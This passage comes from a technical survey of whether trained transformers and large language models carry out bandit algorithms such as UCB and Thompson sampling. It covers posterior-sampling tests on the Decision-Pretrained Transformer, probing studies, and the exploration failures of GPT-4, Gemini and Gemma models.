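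A Bayesian learner that assumes a noise level of 0.3 when the true level is 0.5 would underestimate its standard errors by 40% and explore too little. Good results show that such an error is tolerable over 500 rounds, but not that the network recognised the new noise level. In pricing, Wang and colleagues trained the network at a noise variance of 0.2, and it kept its lead at 0.1 and 0.3. Russo and colleagues likewise report stable accuracy and stopping times for ICPE under moderate changes in the bandits.

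The rule that generates the training histories matters more. In simulations by Lin and colleagues, a network trained only on uniformly random play kept up with Thompson sampling for only about 30 rounds. DPT also trained on random histories but kept up for 500 rounds. This is likely because most of DPT's histories favoured one randomly chosen arm, which received about 64% of the pulls on average. A successful learner produces similarly lopsided histories once it has found a good arm, while uniform play over many rounds almost never does.

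The effect was different when Lee and colleagues trained a second DPT on histories in which the favoured arm was always the best one. When choosing from a fixed dataset, this network behaved like a rule that subtracts the uncertainty bonus and so avoids rarely tried arms. That worked well on data from experts, where frequent pulls suggest that an arm is good. An agent that has to explore for itself needs to favour rarely tried arms instead.

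Longer horizons are a more basic problem. DPT's training histories had up to 500 pulls, and the online tests also stopped at 500. Wang and colleagues tested beyond the training length in the newsvendor problem, where a network trained on 100 rounds remained close to optimal for 200. They did this by giving the network only the most recent rounds, in both training and use.

Such a window would cause trouble in a long bandit run. Once the network has gone a full window without pulling a bad arm, it has no evidence left that the arm is bad. If it retries the arm each time this happens, its regret grows linearly with the number of rounds instead of logarithmically. If it never retries such arms, it can keep pulling a worse arm indefinitely, as the greedy rule does.

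The architecture usually fixes the number of arms. DPT has one input entry and one output for each arm, so a network built for five arms can't be run on six without modification. Results for different numbers of arms therefore usually show that the training method works for each number, not that a trained network generalises to problems with more arms.

### Why equal regret does not identify the algorithm

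DPT matched both UCB and Thompson sampling on five-armed bandits, but it can't be running both, because they choose arms differently given the same history. Algorithms that choose differently can still have nearly the same average regret.

Regret depends only on how often the player pulls each arm. If two arms differ by 0.2 in mean reward, then 20 pulls of the worse arm in 100 rounds give a regret of 4. The regret is the same whether the player alternates between the arms for 40 rounds and then commits to the better one, scatters the 20 pulls at random, or pulls the worse arm whenever its bonus becomes large enough. A network could also match UCB's regret by recognising a familiar type of task from its training, without computing a bonus.

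Averages can also hide rare failures. Suppose a network behaves like Thompson sampling in 98% of runs but gets stuck on the worse of these two arms in the other 2%. The failures add about 2 to its average regret over 500 rounds, which is easy to miss in a test with 200 tasks, but about 40 over 10,000 rounds.

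## Tests of whether a trained network runs the algorithm

To tell apart algorithms with similar regret, researchers must compare their action probabilities. A transformer outputs these probabilities for any history, even one that no player would produce. Researchers can therefore check whether a network meets conditions that every posterior sampler must meet, or find the known algorithm whose choices are closest to the network's. A few studies also examine the network's internal activations.

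### Two conditions for a posterior sampler

Thompson sampling must give the same action probabilities to any two histories with the same sufficient statistic. For example, if arm A has won 6 of 10 pulls and arm B 2 of 4, the 14 pulls can come in 1,261,260 different orders, and Thompson sampling picks B with probability 0.37 after every one of them. A network that gives extra weight to recent pulls would overrate both arms after an order that puts the six losses before the eight wins, and its probability of picking B would likely change.

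The other condition, the martingale property, concerns histories that the model extends by itself. Suppose the model imagines a pull of B, adds the result to the history and computes its action probabilities again. With a uniform prior, the imagined pull wins with probability 3/6. Thompson sampling's probability for B rises to 0.48 after a win and falls to 0.25 after a loss, and the average of the two is still 0.37. In general,

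E[π(a | D and m imagined pulls) | D] = π(a | D)

for every history D, arm a and number m, where π is the action probability and the imagined rewards come from the model's own posterior. If the probability that B is the best arm were expected to rise, it should already be higher.

UCB1 depends only on the counts, so it meets the first condition, but it fails the second. On the 14-pull history it picks B with certainty. If B loses the next two imagined pulls, which happens with probability 3/6 × 4/7 = 2/7, UCB1 switches to A, so its average probability of picking B two pulls later is 0.71 instead of 1.

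Thompson sampling meets both conditions under any prior, so a network that violates either one isn't running it. Meeting both proves much less, since a network that always gives every arm the same probability also meets them.

### Tests on the Decision-Pretrained Transformer

Thompson sampling is the optimum of DPT's training loss, but a small network trained on finite data may not reach it. Chen, Du and colleagues test this in *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?*. They train four-layer networks on five-armed bandits with Gaussian rewards, five-armed bandits with binary rewards, and ten-armed bandits whose rewards are linear in two known features. Most settings follow the original DPT experiments.

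DPT outputs only actions, so it can't generate the rewards that the martingale test needs. Chen and colleagues therefore add two variants that also predict rewards. DPT′ learns to predict the best arm and its reward. GDPT learns to predict the next action and reward in histories generated by Thompson sampling, an approach similar to Algorithm Distillation.

The test of the first condition changes 5,000 histories, each from a different new task, while keeping every arm's pull count and total reward the same. One change sorts the pulls from the lowest reward to the highest. Another, used for Gaussian and linear bandits, replaces each reward with the arm's average plus random noise, adjusted to keep the average the same. The test then checks whether the average shift in the action probabilities is zero for every arm. A random shuffle would not work, because if the original pulls were already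 in random order, a shuffled history would be as likely as the original, and the shifts would average out to zero even in a network that depended heavily on order.

All 168 of these tests rejected the hypothesis of no average shift at the 5% level. They covered all three networks, all three bandits and histories of 25 to 500 pulls. Some histories came from fixed datasets and others from the network's own choices.

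For the martingale tests, DPT′ and GDPT each generated 5,000 continuations of 50 to 450 imagined pulls from a fixed starting history. Of the 160 tests, 158 rejected the martingale hypothesis. The two exceptions, with p-values of 0.099 and 0.094, were for GDPT on win-or-loss bandits, starting from histories it had collected itself.

On Gaussian bandits, GDPT's regret still closely followed that of Thompson sampling, and DPT′ lost about as much reward as Thompson sampling when choosing from a fixed dataset. These results confirm experimentally that a network can match Thompson sampling's regret without being a posterior sampler.

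Chen and colleagues also checked whether sensitivity to order was the main cause of the rejections. They removed their networks' learned position encodings (which the original DPT left out), let every token attend to every other token, and averaged the final outputs, so the order of the pulls could not affect the result. Sorting then had no effect on the probabilities of DPT or DPT′, but every reward-replacement and martingale test still rejected.

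### How large the violations are

These tests show that the networks are not exact posterior samplers for the reward models the tests assume. They might still be close approximations, but the p-values are little help in judging this because 5,000 histories are enough to detect tiny shifts. For example, if the probability of one of five arms shifts by 0.001 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.02 across histories, the test gives a p-value of at most 0.014.

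The p-values determine how large the average shift is compared with its spread. The test statistic is T² = N z̄ᵀS⁻¹z̄, where N is the number of histories, z̄ is the vector of average shifts for all arms but one, and S is the covariance matrix of the shifts. √(T²/N) is the average shift, in standard deviations, for the linear combination of arms where it is largest. The table gives this value for DPT, calculated from the published p-values.

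| Bandit and change | p-values | Average shift, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, sorted | 6 × 10⁻¹⁰⁸ to 1 × 10⁻²⁸² | 0.32 to 0.51 |
| Gaussian, rewards replaced | 7 × 10⁻²³⁰ to below 10⁻³⁰⁰ | 0.46 to over 0.53 |
| Wins and losses, sorted | 5 × 10⁻⁸⁰ to 3 × 10⁻²⁰⁹ | 0.27 to 0.44 |
| Linear, sorted | 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ to 6 × 10⁻⁹³ | 0.14 to 0.30 |
| Linear, rewards replaced | 2 × 10⁻⁴ to 6 × 10⁻⁴⁵ | 0.08 to 0.22 |

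The shifts are systematic, but they could be large or small in absolute terms. For five arms, an average shift of 0.005 and a standard deviation of 0.015 give a p-value of about 10⁻¹¹⁸, as do an average shift of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.15. A shift of 0.005 would hardly matter over a few hundred rounds, but a shift of 0.05 would be a serious error.

A more direct measure is the total variation distance between the network's action probabilities and those of Thompson sampling. Chen and colleagues plot this distance and report that it stays above zero for DPT′ and GDPT on fixed Gaussian data, as it would for any approximation. How large the distance is and whether it shrinks as evidence accumulates matter more than whether it reaches zero, since a constant share of pulls on worse arms makes regret grow linearly.

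The altered histories are also very different from the training data. Under random play, 50 Gaussian rewards arrive in ascending order with probability 1/50!, or about 3 × 10⁻⁶⁵. The replacement noise is uniform between −1 and 1, so its standard deviation is 0.58, compared with 0.3 for the reward noise throughout training. A posterior sampler that is given the noise level ignores this extra spread, but one that estimates the noise level from the data would not. The noise level never varied in training, so the network had no chance to learn to ignore the extra spread. An exact Thompson sampler must pass the test on these histories too, but a network that fails it may still be close to Thompson sampling on the histories that normally arise.

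Even a perfectly trained DPT′ would fail the martingale test, because it learns the reward that an arm gives when it is the best arm. On the 14-pull history, a perfect DPT′ would generate a pull of B 37% of the time, and those pulls would win 66% of the time instead of 50%, because B tends to have a high win rate in the tasks where it is best. Generated pulls of A would win 63% of the time instead of 58%. When DPT′ takes these results as input, it treats them as ordinary pulls, and its average probability for B rises from 0.365 to 0.376 after a single pull. A test with 5,000 continuations would easily detect that shift. The rejections for DPT′ are therefore weak evidence of how close it is to Thompson sampling.

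GDPT doesn't have this problem, because it learns from the rewards of whichever arms Thompson sampling pulled. Its violations were sometimes slight. On win-or-loss bandits, starting from 50 pulls that it had chosen itself, all five p-values were between 0.013 and 0.099, which corresponds to an average shift of 0.04 to 0.05 standard deviations. Starting from 300 or 400 pulls, the p-values were below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Each test used a single starting history, so the particular histories, as well as their length, may explain the difference.

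### Imitating UCB and two other teachers

Wu and colleagues proved that transformers can represent any sufficiently regular algorithm that updates a state. They also trained networks to imitate three such algorithms. The first was a version of UCB with an exploration bonus of 1.5√(ln(t + 1)/N), run on four-armed bandits with wins and losses. The second was Q-learning on random tasks with five states and three actions. The third was a Bayesian planner, which decides what information to gather by working through every possible outcome. All three networks had six layers and token vectors of length 256.

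The table gives the average total variation distance between each network and its teacher. The training histories for UCB and Q-learning had at most 16 steps, and the longer test histories had 32. The planner was trained on up to four calls for information and tested on five to eight.

| Teacher | Untrained network | Trained network | Trained network, longer histories |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCB | 0.490 | 0.009 | 0.019 |
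| Q-learning | 0.408 | 0.016 | 0.067 |
| Bayesian planner | 0.760 | 0.018 | 0.031 |

The network trained on UCB assigns less than 1% of its probability differently from its teacher, which is much stronger evidence that it runs UCB than similar regret would be. Imitation got worse on longer histories, especially for Q-learning. UCB needs only sums over past pulls, which attention can collect in parallel, whereas each Q-learning update depends on the result of the previous one. The larger decline for Q-learning is consistent with this difference, but Wu and colleagues don't claim that it shows which method the network uses.

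The UCB test compared the network only with its teacher. The claim that the network follows the teacher's rule would be stronger if that rule also fitted the network's behavior better than Thompson sampling or UCB with a different bonus did, on histories where these rules disagree.

### Finding the closest algorithm

Wu and colleagues made a similar comparison on a different task. The network has to identify a hidden target from four possibilities by calling tools, whose results depend on the target with certain probabilities. Each call uses up part of a limited budget. Unlike in a bandit, these probabilities are known, and the tool results are not rewards.

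They compared the trained networks with five candidate algorithms that use the same Bayesian update but choose actions differently:

- the full planner, which considers all remaining calls;
- a two-step planner, which looks two calls ahead;
- the knowledge gradient, which looks one call ahead;
- entropy reduction, which picks the tool expected to reduce uncertainty most for its cost;
- a fixed plan, which chooses all its calls before seeing any results.

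These algorithms agree on many histories, so an average over ordinary runs could hide their differences. Wu and colleagues therefore searched 200,000 simulated tasks and selected 4,096 histories on which at least two of the four main candidates (all but the two-step planner) differ by a distance of 0.10 or more. They chose the histories before testing any network on them.

The networks learned from different rewards. An outcome reward gives credit only for a correct final answer and subtracts a penalty for the calls. A one-step reward gives credit for immediate progress, such as greater confidence in the leading answer. A third reward also gives credit for progress, but its intermediate rewards cancel out over a full run, so the best actions are the same as under the outcome reward. Another network learned by imitating the full planner. The table shows each network's average distance from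 the candidates.

| Training | Full planner | Two-step planner | Knowledge gradient | Entropy reduction | Fixed plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward | 0.043 | 0.081 | 0.182 | 0.249 | 0.286 |
| One-step reward | 0.219 | 0.174 | 0.047 | 0.138 | 0.275 |
| Progress reward with the same best actions | 0.046 | 0.084 | 0.184 | 0.254 | 0.289 |
| Imitation of the full planner | 0.018 | 0.075 | 0.214 | 0.267 | 0.301 |

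With the architecture and tasks held fixed, changing the training reward changed which candidate fitted best. On another 1,024 histories where the full planner and the knowledge gradient choose different actions, the network trained on outcomes agreed with the full planner 89% of the time and with the knowledge gradient 8% of the time. The network trained on the one-step reward agreed with the full planner 11% of the time and with the knowledge gradient 87% of the time.

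Wu and colleagues used a discount factor γ to set how much later progress counted towards earlier actions. With γ = 0, only immediate progress counted, and with γ = 1, all later progress counted in full. As γ rose from 0 to 1, the networks moved gradually from one algorithm to the other, and their agreement with the full planner rose from 7% to 88%.

The results at intermediate values of γ show how much the closest match depends on the list of candidates. At γ = 0.70, the network's distance was 0.077 from the two-step planner, 0.118 from the knowledge gradient and 0.128 from the full planner, so the knowledge gradient would have been the closest match if the two-step planner had been left out. At γ = 0.90, three training runs were closest to the full planner and two to the two-step planner. An algorithm not on the list might fit better still. Wu and colleagues say that the method finds the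 closest policy in the chosen family but "does not identify a unique internal algorithm."

The effect of the reward also appeared in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a pretrained language model fine-tuned on text versions of the same task. With the outcome reward, the model was closer to the full planner (distance 0.131) than to the knowledge gradient (0.191). With the one-step reward, it was closer to the knowledge gradient (0.114 versus 0.268). Rewording the tool descriptions didn't change which candidate was closest. Swapping the descriptions between tools left the model far from every candidate, so its choices depended on what the descriptions said.

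### Looking inside the network

The networks trained on outcome and one-step rewards chose differently but stored nearly the same information about the target. Wu and colleagues fitted a linear probe to each network's activations to recover the Bayesian posterior, with errors of 0.021 and 0.024 standard deviations. Reordering the evidence changed the networks' action probabilities by only 0.014 and 0.016 on average, so both nearly met the condition that order should not matter. The networks differed in how they used the posterior to choose, which a probe for the posterior would not detect.

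Another test changed the number of calls left from two to four while keeping the evidence and the currently available actions the same. This shifted the full planner's probabilities by 0.204, those of the network trained on outcomes by 0.187, and those of the network trained on one-step rewards by 0.021. Of the two networks, only the one trained on outcomes therefore made choices that depended much on what it could still do later.

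For the network that imitated UCB, a linear probe recovered each arm's pull count and total reward with an error of 0.006 standard deviations. If a count typically varies by two or three pulls, this is an error of less than 0.02 pulls. For an untrained transformer, the error was 1.000, no better than always guessing the average. When Wu and colleagues shuffled the rewards between histories, the trained network's error rose to 0.741. It stayed below 1 because the unshuffled actions still revealed the pull counts. They also checked that the decoded values changed correctly after each new pull, and found an error of 0.008.

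Thompson sampling and the greedy rule need the same counts and totals as UCB, so a probe that recovers them doesn't show that the network computes an exploration bonus.

In an earlier study, *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) looked for the whole state of an algorithm inside recurrent networks. They trained the networks to maximise discounted reward on two-armed bandits lasting 20 rounds. The optimal rule for this goal gives each arm a number called a Gittins index, based on the arm's wins and losses, and pulls the arm with the highest index. This rule differs from both UCB and Thompson sampling. The trained networks earned almost the same reward as the optimal rule, and ten separate training runs converged to similar behaviour.

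To compare the internal computations, Mikulik and colleagues trained an MLP to translate the optimal agent's state into the network's state, then checked whether the network still chose well from the translated state. For win-or-loss bandits, the optimal agent's state consists of the wins and losses of each arm. They also trained a translation in the other direction, which recovers these counts from the network's state, as an ordinary probe does. If it succeeds, the network's state contains the counts. Predicting the network's state from the counts alone is a stronger test, because it works only if the network has discarded other details, such as the order of the pulls. Both translations worked well, but they covered only the few directions in which the network's state varied most.

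The states often matched no better after training than before. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that an untrained recurrent network already mixes its inputs into a state from which a flexible translator can recover the counts. The choices made from the translated states are therefore better evidence than the match between states. On bandits, however, Mikulik and colleagues compared these choices only by reward, because several different policies can be optimal. The title's claim that the networks "implement" the optimal agent is thus better supported for the prediction tasks, where they could compare the output probabilities directly.

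Another question, in tasks with several states, is whether a network learns the values of actions directly or builds a model of the environment and plans with it. Wu and colleagues cite *From Memories to Maps* (2025), Fang and Rajan's study of the mechanisms of in-context reinforcement learning in transformers, as one of the works that distinguish between these strategies.

A researcher could test whether a bandit network uses its stored counts, and with which rule, by changing the activations that encode them. Wu and colleagues changed only the prompt. On the 14-pull history, the researcher could make the activations encode 4 wins in 8 pulls for B instead of 2 in 4, and leave the round number unchanged. B's average would stay at 0.50, but its UCB1 bonus would fall from 1.15 to 0.81, so a network that computes UCB1 should switch from B to A. Under Thompson sampling, the probability of choosing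 B would fall only from 0.37 to 0.34, and the greedy rule would choose A both before and after the change.

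## Whether general language models explore as these algorithms do

General language models such as GPT-4, Gemini and Gemma are transformers, but the existence proofs do not strictly apply to them. The constructions take numerical vectors with an entry for each arm or feature, whereas a language model receives a line of text such as "blue button, reward 1" as several tokens. Large language models are probably big enough to run UCB1, since with a fixed set of arms it takes a fixed number of layers and these models have dozens.

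The proofs don't show which weights a model will learn from ordinary pretraining, where it is trained to predict the next token of text. Algorithm Distillation suggests that a network trained on records of an algorithm's choices learns to continue them as the algorithm would. Ordinary text probably contains many explanations of UCB but few long records of its choices, so a model might state the formula correctly and still not apply it when picking an arm.

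### Three ways to follow UCB

If arm A has won 6 of 10 pulls and arm B has won 2 of 4, UCB1 picks B. A language model can reach the same answer in three ways:

- It can compute the answer within a forward pass and output "B" at once. All the counting, dividing and comparing then happens inside the layers, as in the constructions.
- It can write out the calculation in its reasoning: the two averages, the two bonuses, the sums of 1.33 and 1.65, and then the choice.
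- It can call code. The model writes a short program, and a computer outside the network does the arithmetic.

Only the first way would show that the weights implement UCB in the sense of the proofs. In many experiments, outside code also does part of the computation by reducing the history to pull counts and averages and putting these in the prompt. The model then only has to compute the bonus and compare the arms.

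### How GPT-4 failed in 2024

Krishnamurthy and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both in their versions of June 2023, and the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. The main experiment used five arms, a gap of 0.2 and runs of 100 rounds. Five yes-or-no choices gave 32 prompt designs:

- the arms were buttons to press or advertisements to show;
- the instructions were neutral or hinted at the need to explore;
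- the history was a raw list or a summary of each arm's pulls and average reward;
- the model named one arm or gave a probability for each arm;
- the model answered directly or reasoned in writing first.

Direct answers test the forward pass, and written reasoning allows the second way, although the prompts did not ask for UCB.

The models failed in two ways. In a suffix failure, the model never returns to the best arm after some early point. The study measures this by counting runs with no pulls of that arm in the second half. In a uniform-like failure, the model keeps pulling all arms about equally often. The study measures this by multiplying the least-pulled arm's share of the pulls by the number of arms, which gives 1 when the pulls are perfectly even. The table gives results for GPT-4, with ten runs per prompt, and for the standard algorithms.

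| | Runs with a suffix failure | Evenness of pulls | Rounds on the arm with the best average |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCB | 2% | 0.18 | 76% |
| Thompson sampling | 1% | 0.28 | 62% |
| Greedy rule | 48% | 0.05 | 100% |
| GPT-4, raw history, direct answer | 50% | 0.03 | 52% |
| The same, at temperature 1 | 40% | 0.04 | 46% |
| The same, answering with probabilities | 0% | 0.41 | 45% |
| GPT-4, summary, direct answer | 60% | 0.07 | 99% |
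| GPT-4, hint, summary, one request to reason | 30% | 0.09 | 93% |
| GPT-4, hint, summary, repeated request to reason | 0% | 0.33 | 69% |

Only the last configuration avoided both failures. It used the buttons scenario and temperature 0, at which the model always outputs the most probable token. Repeating the request for reasoning mattered because GPT-4 often skipped the reasoning when the instructions mentioned it only once. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did worse than GPT-4 throughout. On an easier bandit with four arms and a gap of 0.5, GPT-4 avoided suffix failures with most prompts, but it mostly played greedily, which usually works when the gap is that large.

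Asking the model for a probability for each arm resembles Thompson sampling most closely in form, because a program then draws the arm from those probabilities. But GPT-4's probabilities stayed too even across the arms, and in runs of 200 rounds its choices did not become more concentrated over time.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues reran the successful prompt for 40 runs of 200 rounds each and compared it with a version that gave the raw history instead of the summary. Suffix failures occurred in 3% of runs with the summary and 12% without it. They conclude that the summary, which was computed outside the model, was essential. But that is one run against five out of 40, and a difference that large would arise by chance fairly often (p = 0.20 in Fisher's exact test). There is stronger evidence that GPT-4 needed some help than that it needed the summary in particular.

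The successful configuration also earned no more reward than the others in the median run. On a scale where 0 means always pulling a worse arm and 1 means always pulling the best, it scored 0.54, against 0.65 with the raw history, 0.60 for the greedy rule and 0.70 for UCB. The median overstates how well the greedy rule does, because the rule gets stuck in slightly fewer than half of its runs. Stuck runs would lose far more reward over a longer horizon, as they did when GPT-4 with the basic prompt played for 500 rounds and had suffix failures in more than 60% of runs.

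According to Krishnamurthy and colleagues, the successful configuration behaved most like Thompson sampling, in that it switched arms often and moved gradually towards the best one. It can't have been running Thompson sampling itself, since at temperature 0 the same history always leads to the same choice.

### Counting and choosing

When GPT-4 was given a summary of the history, with the counting done by outside code, and asked to answer directly, it still didn't explore. It chose the arm with the best average in 99% of rounds. When it was given the raw history instead, it chose that arm in 52% of rounds, which could mean that it followed some other rule or that it couldn't work out the averages.

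Harris and Slivkins (2025) test exploration and exploitation separately in *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?*, and the revised paper covers models up to GPT-5.2. In their simplest test, a model reads a raw list of wins and losses for five arms and must name the arm with the highest average. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse when the list was longer or the top two averages were closer. GPT-5-mini, a reasoning model that writes intermediate text before it answers, was right every time.

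The newer models therefore do not have the difficulty with raw histories that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had, at least with five arms. This test does not show whether they explore, because every arm had the same number of rewards. UCB's bonus would be equal for all of them, so UCB and the greedy rule would choose the same arm. Harris and Slivkins did not have the GPT-5 models play a bandit from start to finish.

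*EVOLvE* (Nie, Su and colleagues, 2024) tested Gemma and Gemini 1.5 models on 16 ordinary bandits with five or 20 arms, and on two contextual bandits built from movie ratings, in which the model recommends a film to a new user in every round. In one version of the prompt, outside code supplies each arm's UCB bonus as well as its estimated reward, so the model only has to add two numbers per arm and choose the arm with the largest sum.

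The table shows each model's win rate, which is the percentage of comparisons it won across all competitors and tasks. A model wins a comparison if its total reward was significantly higher than the competitor's over 30 runs. Undecided comparisons don't count as wins.

| What the prompt contains | Gemini 1.5 Flash, ordinary | Gemini 1.5 Pro, ordinary | Gemini 1.5 Flash, contextual | Gemini 1.5 Pro, contextual |
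|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw history | 27.7 | 45.5 | 0.0 | 7.1 |
| Counts and averages | 34.8 | 60.0 | – | – |
| Estimates and UCB bonuses | 32.2 | 59.6 | 46.4 | 64.3 |
| UCB or LinUCB itself, for comparison | 90.6 | 90.6 | 96.4 | 96.4 |

On ordinary bandits, giving the models the bonuses did not improve on giving them only the counts and averages. A model that reliably added each arm's average and bonus and chose the arm with the largest sum would have matched UCB, but neither Gemini model came close. In the Bernoulli tasks, Gemini 1.5 Flash with the bonuses had spent 16.8% of its pulls on the best arm by round 1,000, while UCB had spent 65.0%. Random play would give 20% with five arms and 5% with 20. The bonuses helped a lot on contextual bandits, because there the outside code also did the regression that requires so many layers in the LinUCB construction.

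### Writing out the calculation

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) test the second way most directly in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*. They used the 2, 9 and 27 billion parameter versions of Gemma 2, a family of open models from 2024, and instructed the largest to write down the UCB algorithm, compute every arm's value from the history and act on the result. The model could use up to 2,048 tokens per round and played 64 bandits of 50 rounds each.

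The model's calculation gave the correct arm the highest value in 87% of rounds. But the model acted "greedily" 58% of the time and chose the arm that UCB recommends only 21% of the time. The paper describes the last two figures as shares of the rounds with correct reasoning, although its totals suggest that they are shares of all rounds. Under either reading, the model acted on a correct calculation only about a fifth to a quarter of the time. Schmied and colleagues call this the knowing-doing gap.

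The study defines a greedy action as the arm with the highest UCB value among those the model has already tried. This can differ from UCB's choice only if UCB ranks an untried arm first. So in most rounds there was an arm the model had never pulled, its own calculation usually ranked that arm first, and it pulled one it had already tried instead. Recognising that an untried arm comes first takes almost no arithmetic, so the 87% is weak evidence that the model could compute averages, logarithms and square roots correctly.

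UCB tries every arm at the start, but the Gemma 2 models left many arms untried when they weren't told to use UCB. With ten arms, 50 rounds and written reasoning, the smallest model tried 40% of the arms and the two larger ones tried 65%. When they answered directly, in a single forward pass, all three tried about 25%. They tried most of these arms within the first ten rounds.

The smallest model also became more likely to choose an action the more often it appeared in the history, whatever its reward, whereas UCB's bonus for an action shrinks with each repetition. Schmied and colleagues gave the model histories in which one action was repeated up to 100 times, and at high repetition it chose that action 96% of the time. The largest model chose the repeated action only 14% of the time and otherwise tended to play greedily.

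When a program made the models try every arm once at the start, the 27-billion-parameter model came close to UCB's regret. Its main weakness over 50 rounds was therefore in starting to explore rather than in using the results. This is consistent with GPT-4's behavior, as it chose greedily 99% of the time when given a summary.

### Calling code

An interpreter can run UCB1 without error, so an experiment that gives a model an interpreter mainly tests whether the model picks a suitable method, passes on the data correctly and follows the result. Harris and Slivkins gave GPT-4 and GPT-4o a Python interpreter, but only for exploitation, where the model chooses the best action for a new context from a fixed history. This corresponds to the regression part of LinUCB without the exploration bonus.

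One puzzle had two actions, two context features and rewards that were linear in the features. The code interpreter clearly improved both models, and GPT-4 with it outperformed GPT-5.2 without it. The GPT-5 models were not set up to use the interpreter at the time. The GPT-4 experiment cost about $70 and took more than six hours with the interpreter, compared with a few dollars and under five minutes without it.

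The prompt left out that the rewards were linear, so the model had to come up with a linear fit on its own. Linear regression did better than every model. In a second puzzle, the contexts were descriptions of objects in a room and the rewards were not linear. Linear regression chose correctly in only about 70% of cases, and all the models still did worse. The GPT-4o version with the code interpreter did worst of the GPT-4o versions, so access to code helps little if the model writes the wrong program.

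Harris and Slivkins also tried to shorten the history outside the model, by keeping only the past contexts nearest to the new one or by averaging over clusters of contexts. With two actions, two features and 4,000 rounds, GPT-4 chose correctly about 80–90% of the time when it answered directly and 60–85% when it reasoned in writing. With five actions, five features and 1,000 rounds, GPT-4o chose correctly about 60% of the time with the best of these methods, compared with 20% for random guessing. A short, readable summary of a contextual bandit's history loses information, unlike the counts and averages of an ordinary bandit, so the summarizing that worked for GPT-4 in 2024 doesn't extend easily beyond simple bandits.

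### Exploration from outside the model's choices

A language model can learn from rewards without following UCB or Thompson sampling. *LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners* (Monea, Bosselut and colleagues, 2024) turned text classification into a contextual bandit. In the Banking77 task, the model reads a bank customer's question, names one of 77 categories and is told only whether it was right. The models had to output a category directly, so this tests learning within the forward pass. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose from 6.2% to 72.2% over 10,000 questions, with no change to its weights.

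The models learned from the rewards, because accuracy barely improved when the researchers removed or inverted them. They also learned, though less, when the category names were meaningless. On a task with 150 categories, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy rose from 0.8% to 27.6%. Among Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, the larger ones were more accurate.

This success depended on two changes. Monea and colleagues deleted every wrong answer from the history, because the models learned little when it contained all their attempts. They also added randomness, either by sampling answers at a high temperature or by showing the model a fresh random tenth of its past successes for each question. They found the random subsets more stable.

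Deleting the failures rules out UCB and Thompson sampling. In the 14-pull history, it would leave six successes for A and two for B, which is too little to recover the averages of 0.60 and 0.50. An action that had failed on all ten tries would look the same as one the model had never tried. The random subsets loosely resemble bootstrap versions of Thompson sampling, which resample the data instead of drawing from the posterior, but those versions keep the failures. The exploration here comes from random sampling and the model's existing associations with the categories, and the successes then serve as ordinary labelled examples.

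Harris and Slivkins deliberately use such prior knowledge. When there are thousands of possible actions, a language model proposes a short list, and ordinary code runs UCB1 on it. In one task, the model selected ten of 1,682 films for a particular user, and UCB1 then made 1,000 recommendations from that list. The total reward was 735 with a list from Mistral-7B, 672 with one from Qwen-2.5 and 570 with a random list. In another task, GPT-4o suggested titles for a paper from its abstract, and the reward was similarity to the real title. It did much better than a method that retrieved titles of related papers.

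The model makes its proposals before the first reward, so they don't respond to uncertainty in the data. They act as a prior does in Thompson sampling, and the model never has to compute an exploration bonus.

### Fine-tuning on UCB histories or on rewards

Training a language model on UCB's actions is Algorithm Distillation starting from a pretrained network. Nie and colleagues fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash to predict UCB's next action directly from the history, which aims at the first way of following UCB. Each training set for ordinary bandits contained 50 UCB runs. With raw histories, fine-tuning raised the win rate from 27.7 to 65.6. This was higher than the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro achieved with any prompt, but lower than UCB's 90.6. Training only on easy bandits with five arms also improved performance on hard ones with 20 arms, where the win rate was 48.4, compared with 34.0 for the original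 model given a summary of the history.

Fine-tuning on a condensed form of the history gave a win rate of only 28.3. Nie and colleagues suggest that raw histories contain richer information, but UCB needs only the counts and averages, so the difference between the two formats more likely reflects how easily the model learned from each. The difference would be surprising in a network that had learned to compute UCB from the counts.

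The contextual results fit the theory better. After fine-tuning on 200 LinUCB runs with raw histories, Flash had a win rate of 28.6. When both the training data and the test prompts included the estimates and bonuses, it reached 89.3, close to LinUCB's 96.4. Flash learned to combine the estimates and bonuses, which it had not done reliably before, but it did not learn to carry out the regression that produces them.

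Schmied and colleagues used far more data, 32,000 UCB runs of 50 rounds each. They trained one version of Gemma 2 to output UCB's action directly and another to write out the calculation first. Both versions reached regret comparable to UCB's, so training can largely close the knowing-doing gap.

They also fine-tuned the models by reinforcement learning on bandit rewards, with no UCB examples to copy. After 30,000 updates, the 2-billion-parameter model had lower regret, and the share of arms it tried was about 12 percentage points higher. Adding a reward of 1 during training each time the model tried a new arm raised that share from about 50% to 70%. Without written reasoning, the fine-tuned model barely matched the performance that the model had with written reasoning before fine-tuning.

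Fifty rounds are too few to show whether the models fine-tuned on UCB learned its bonus. With ten arms, a player who tries each arm once and then mostly picks the one with the best average can do about as well as UCB over such a short run. The 27-billion-parameter model did so when a program made its first ten choices. With 20 arms, the larger models had lower regret than UCB after 50 rounds even without fine-tuning, because UCB used 20 of those rounds to try each arm once. A longer run would show whether a fine-tuned model returns to an arm that started badly, as UCB does.
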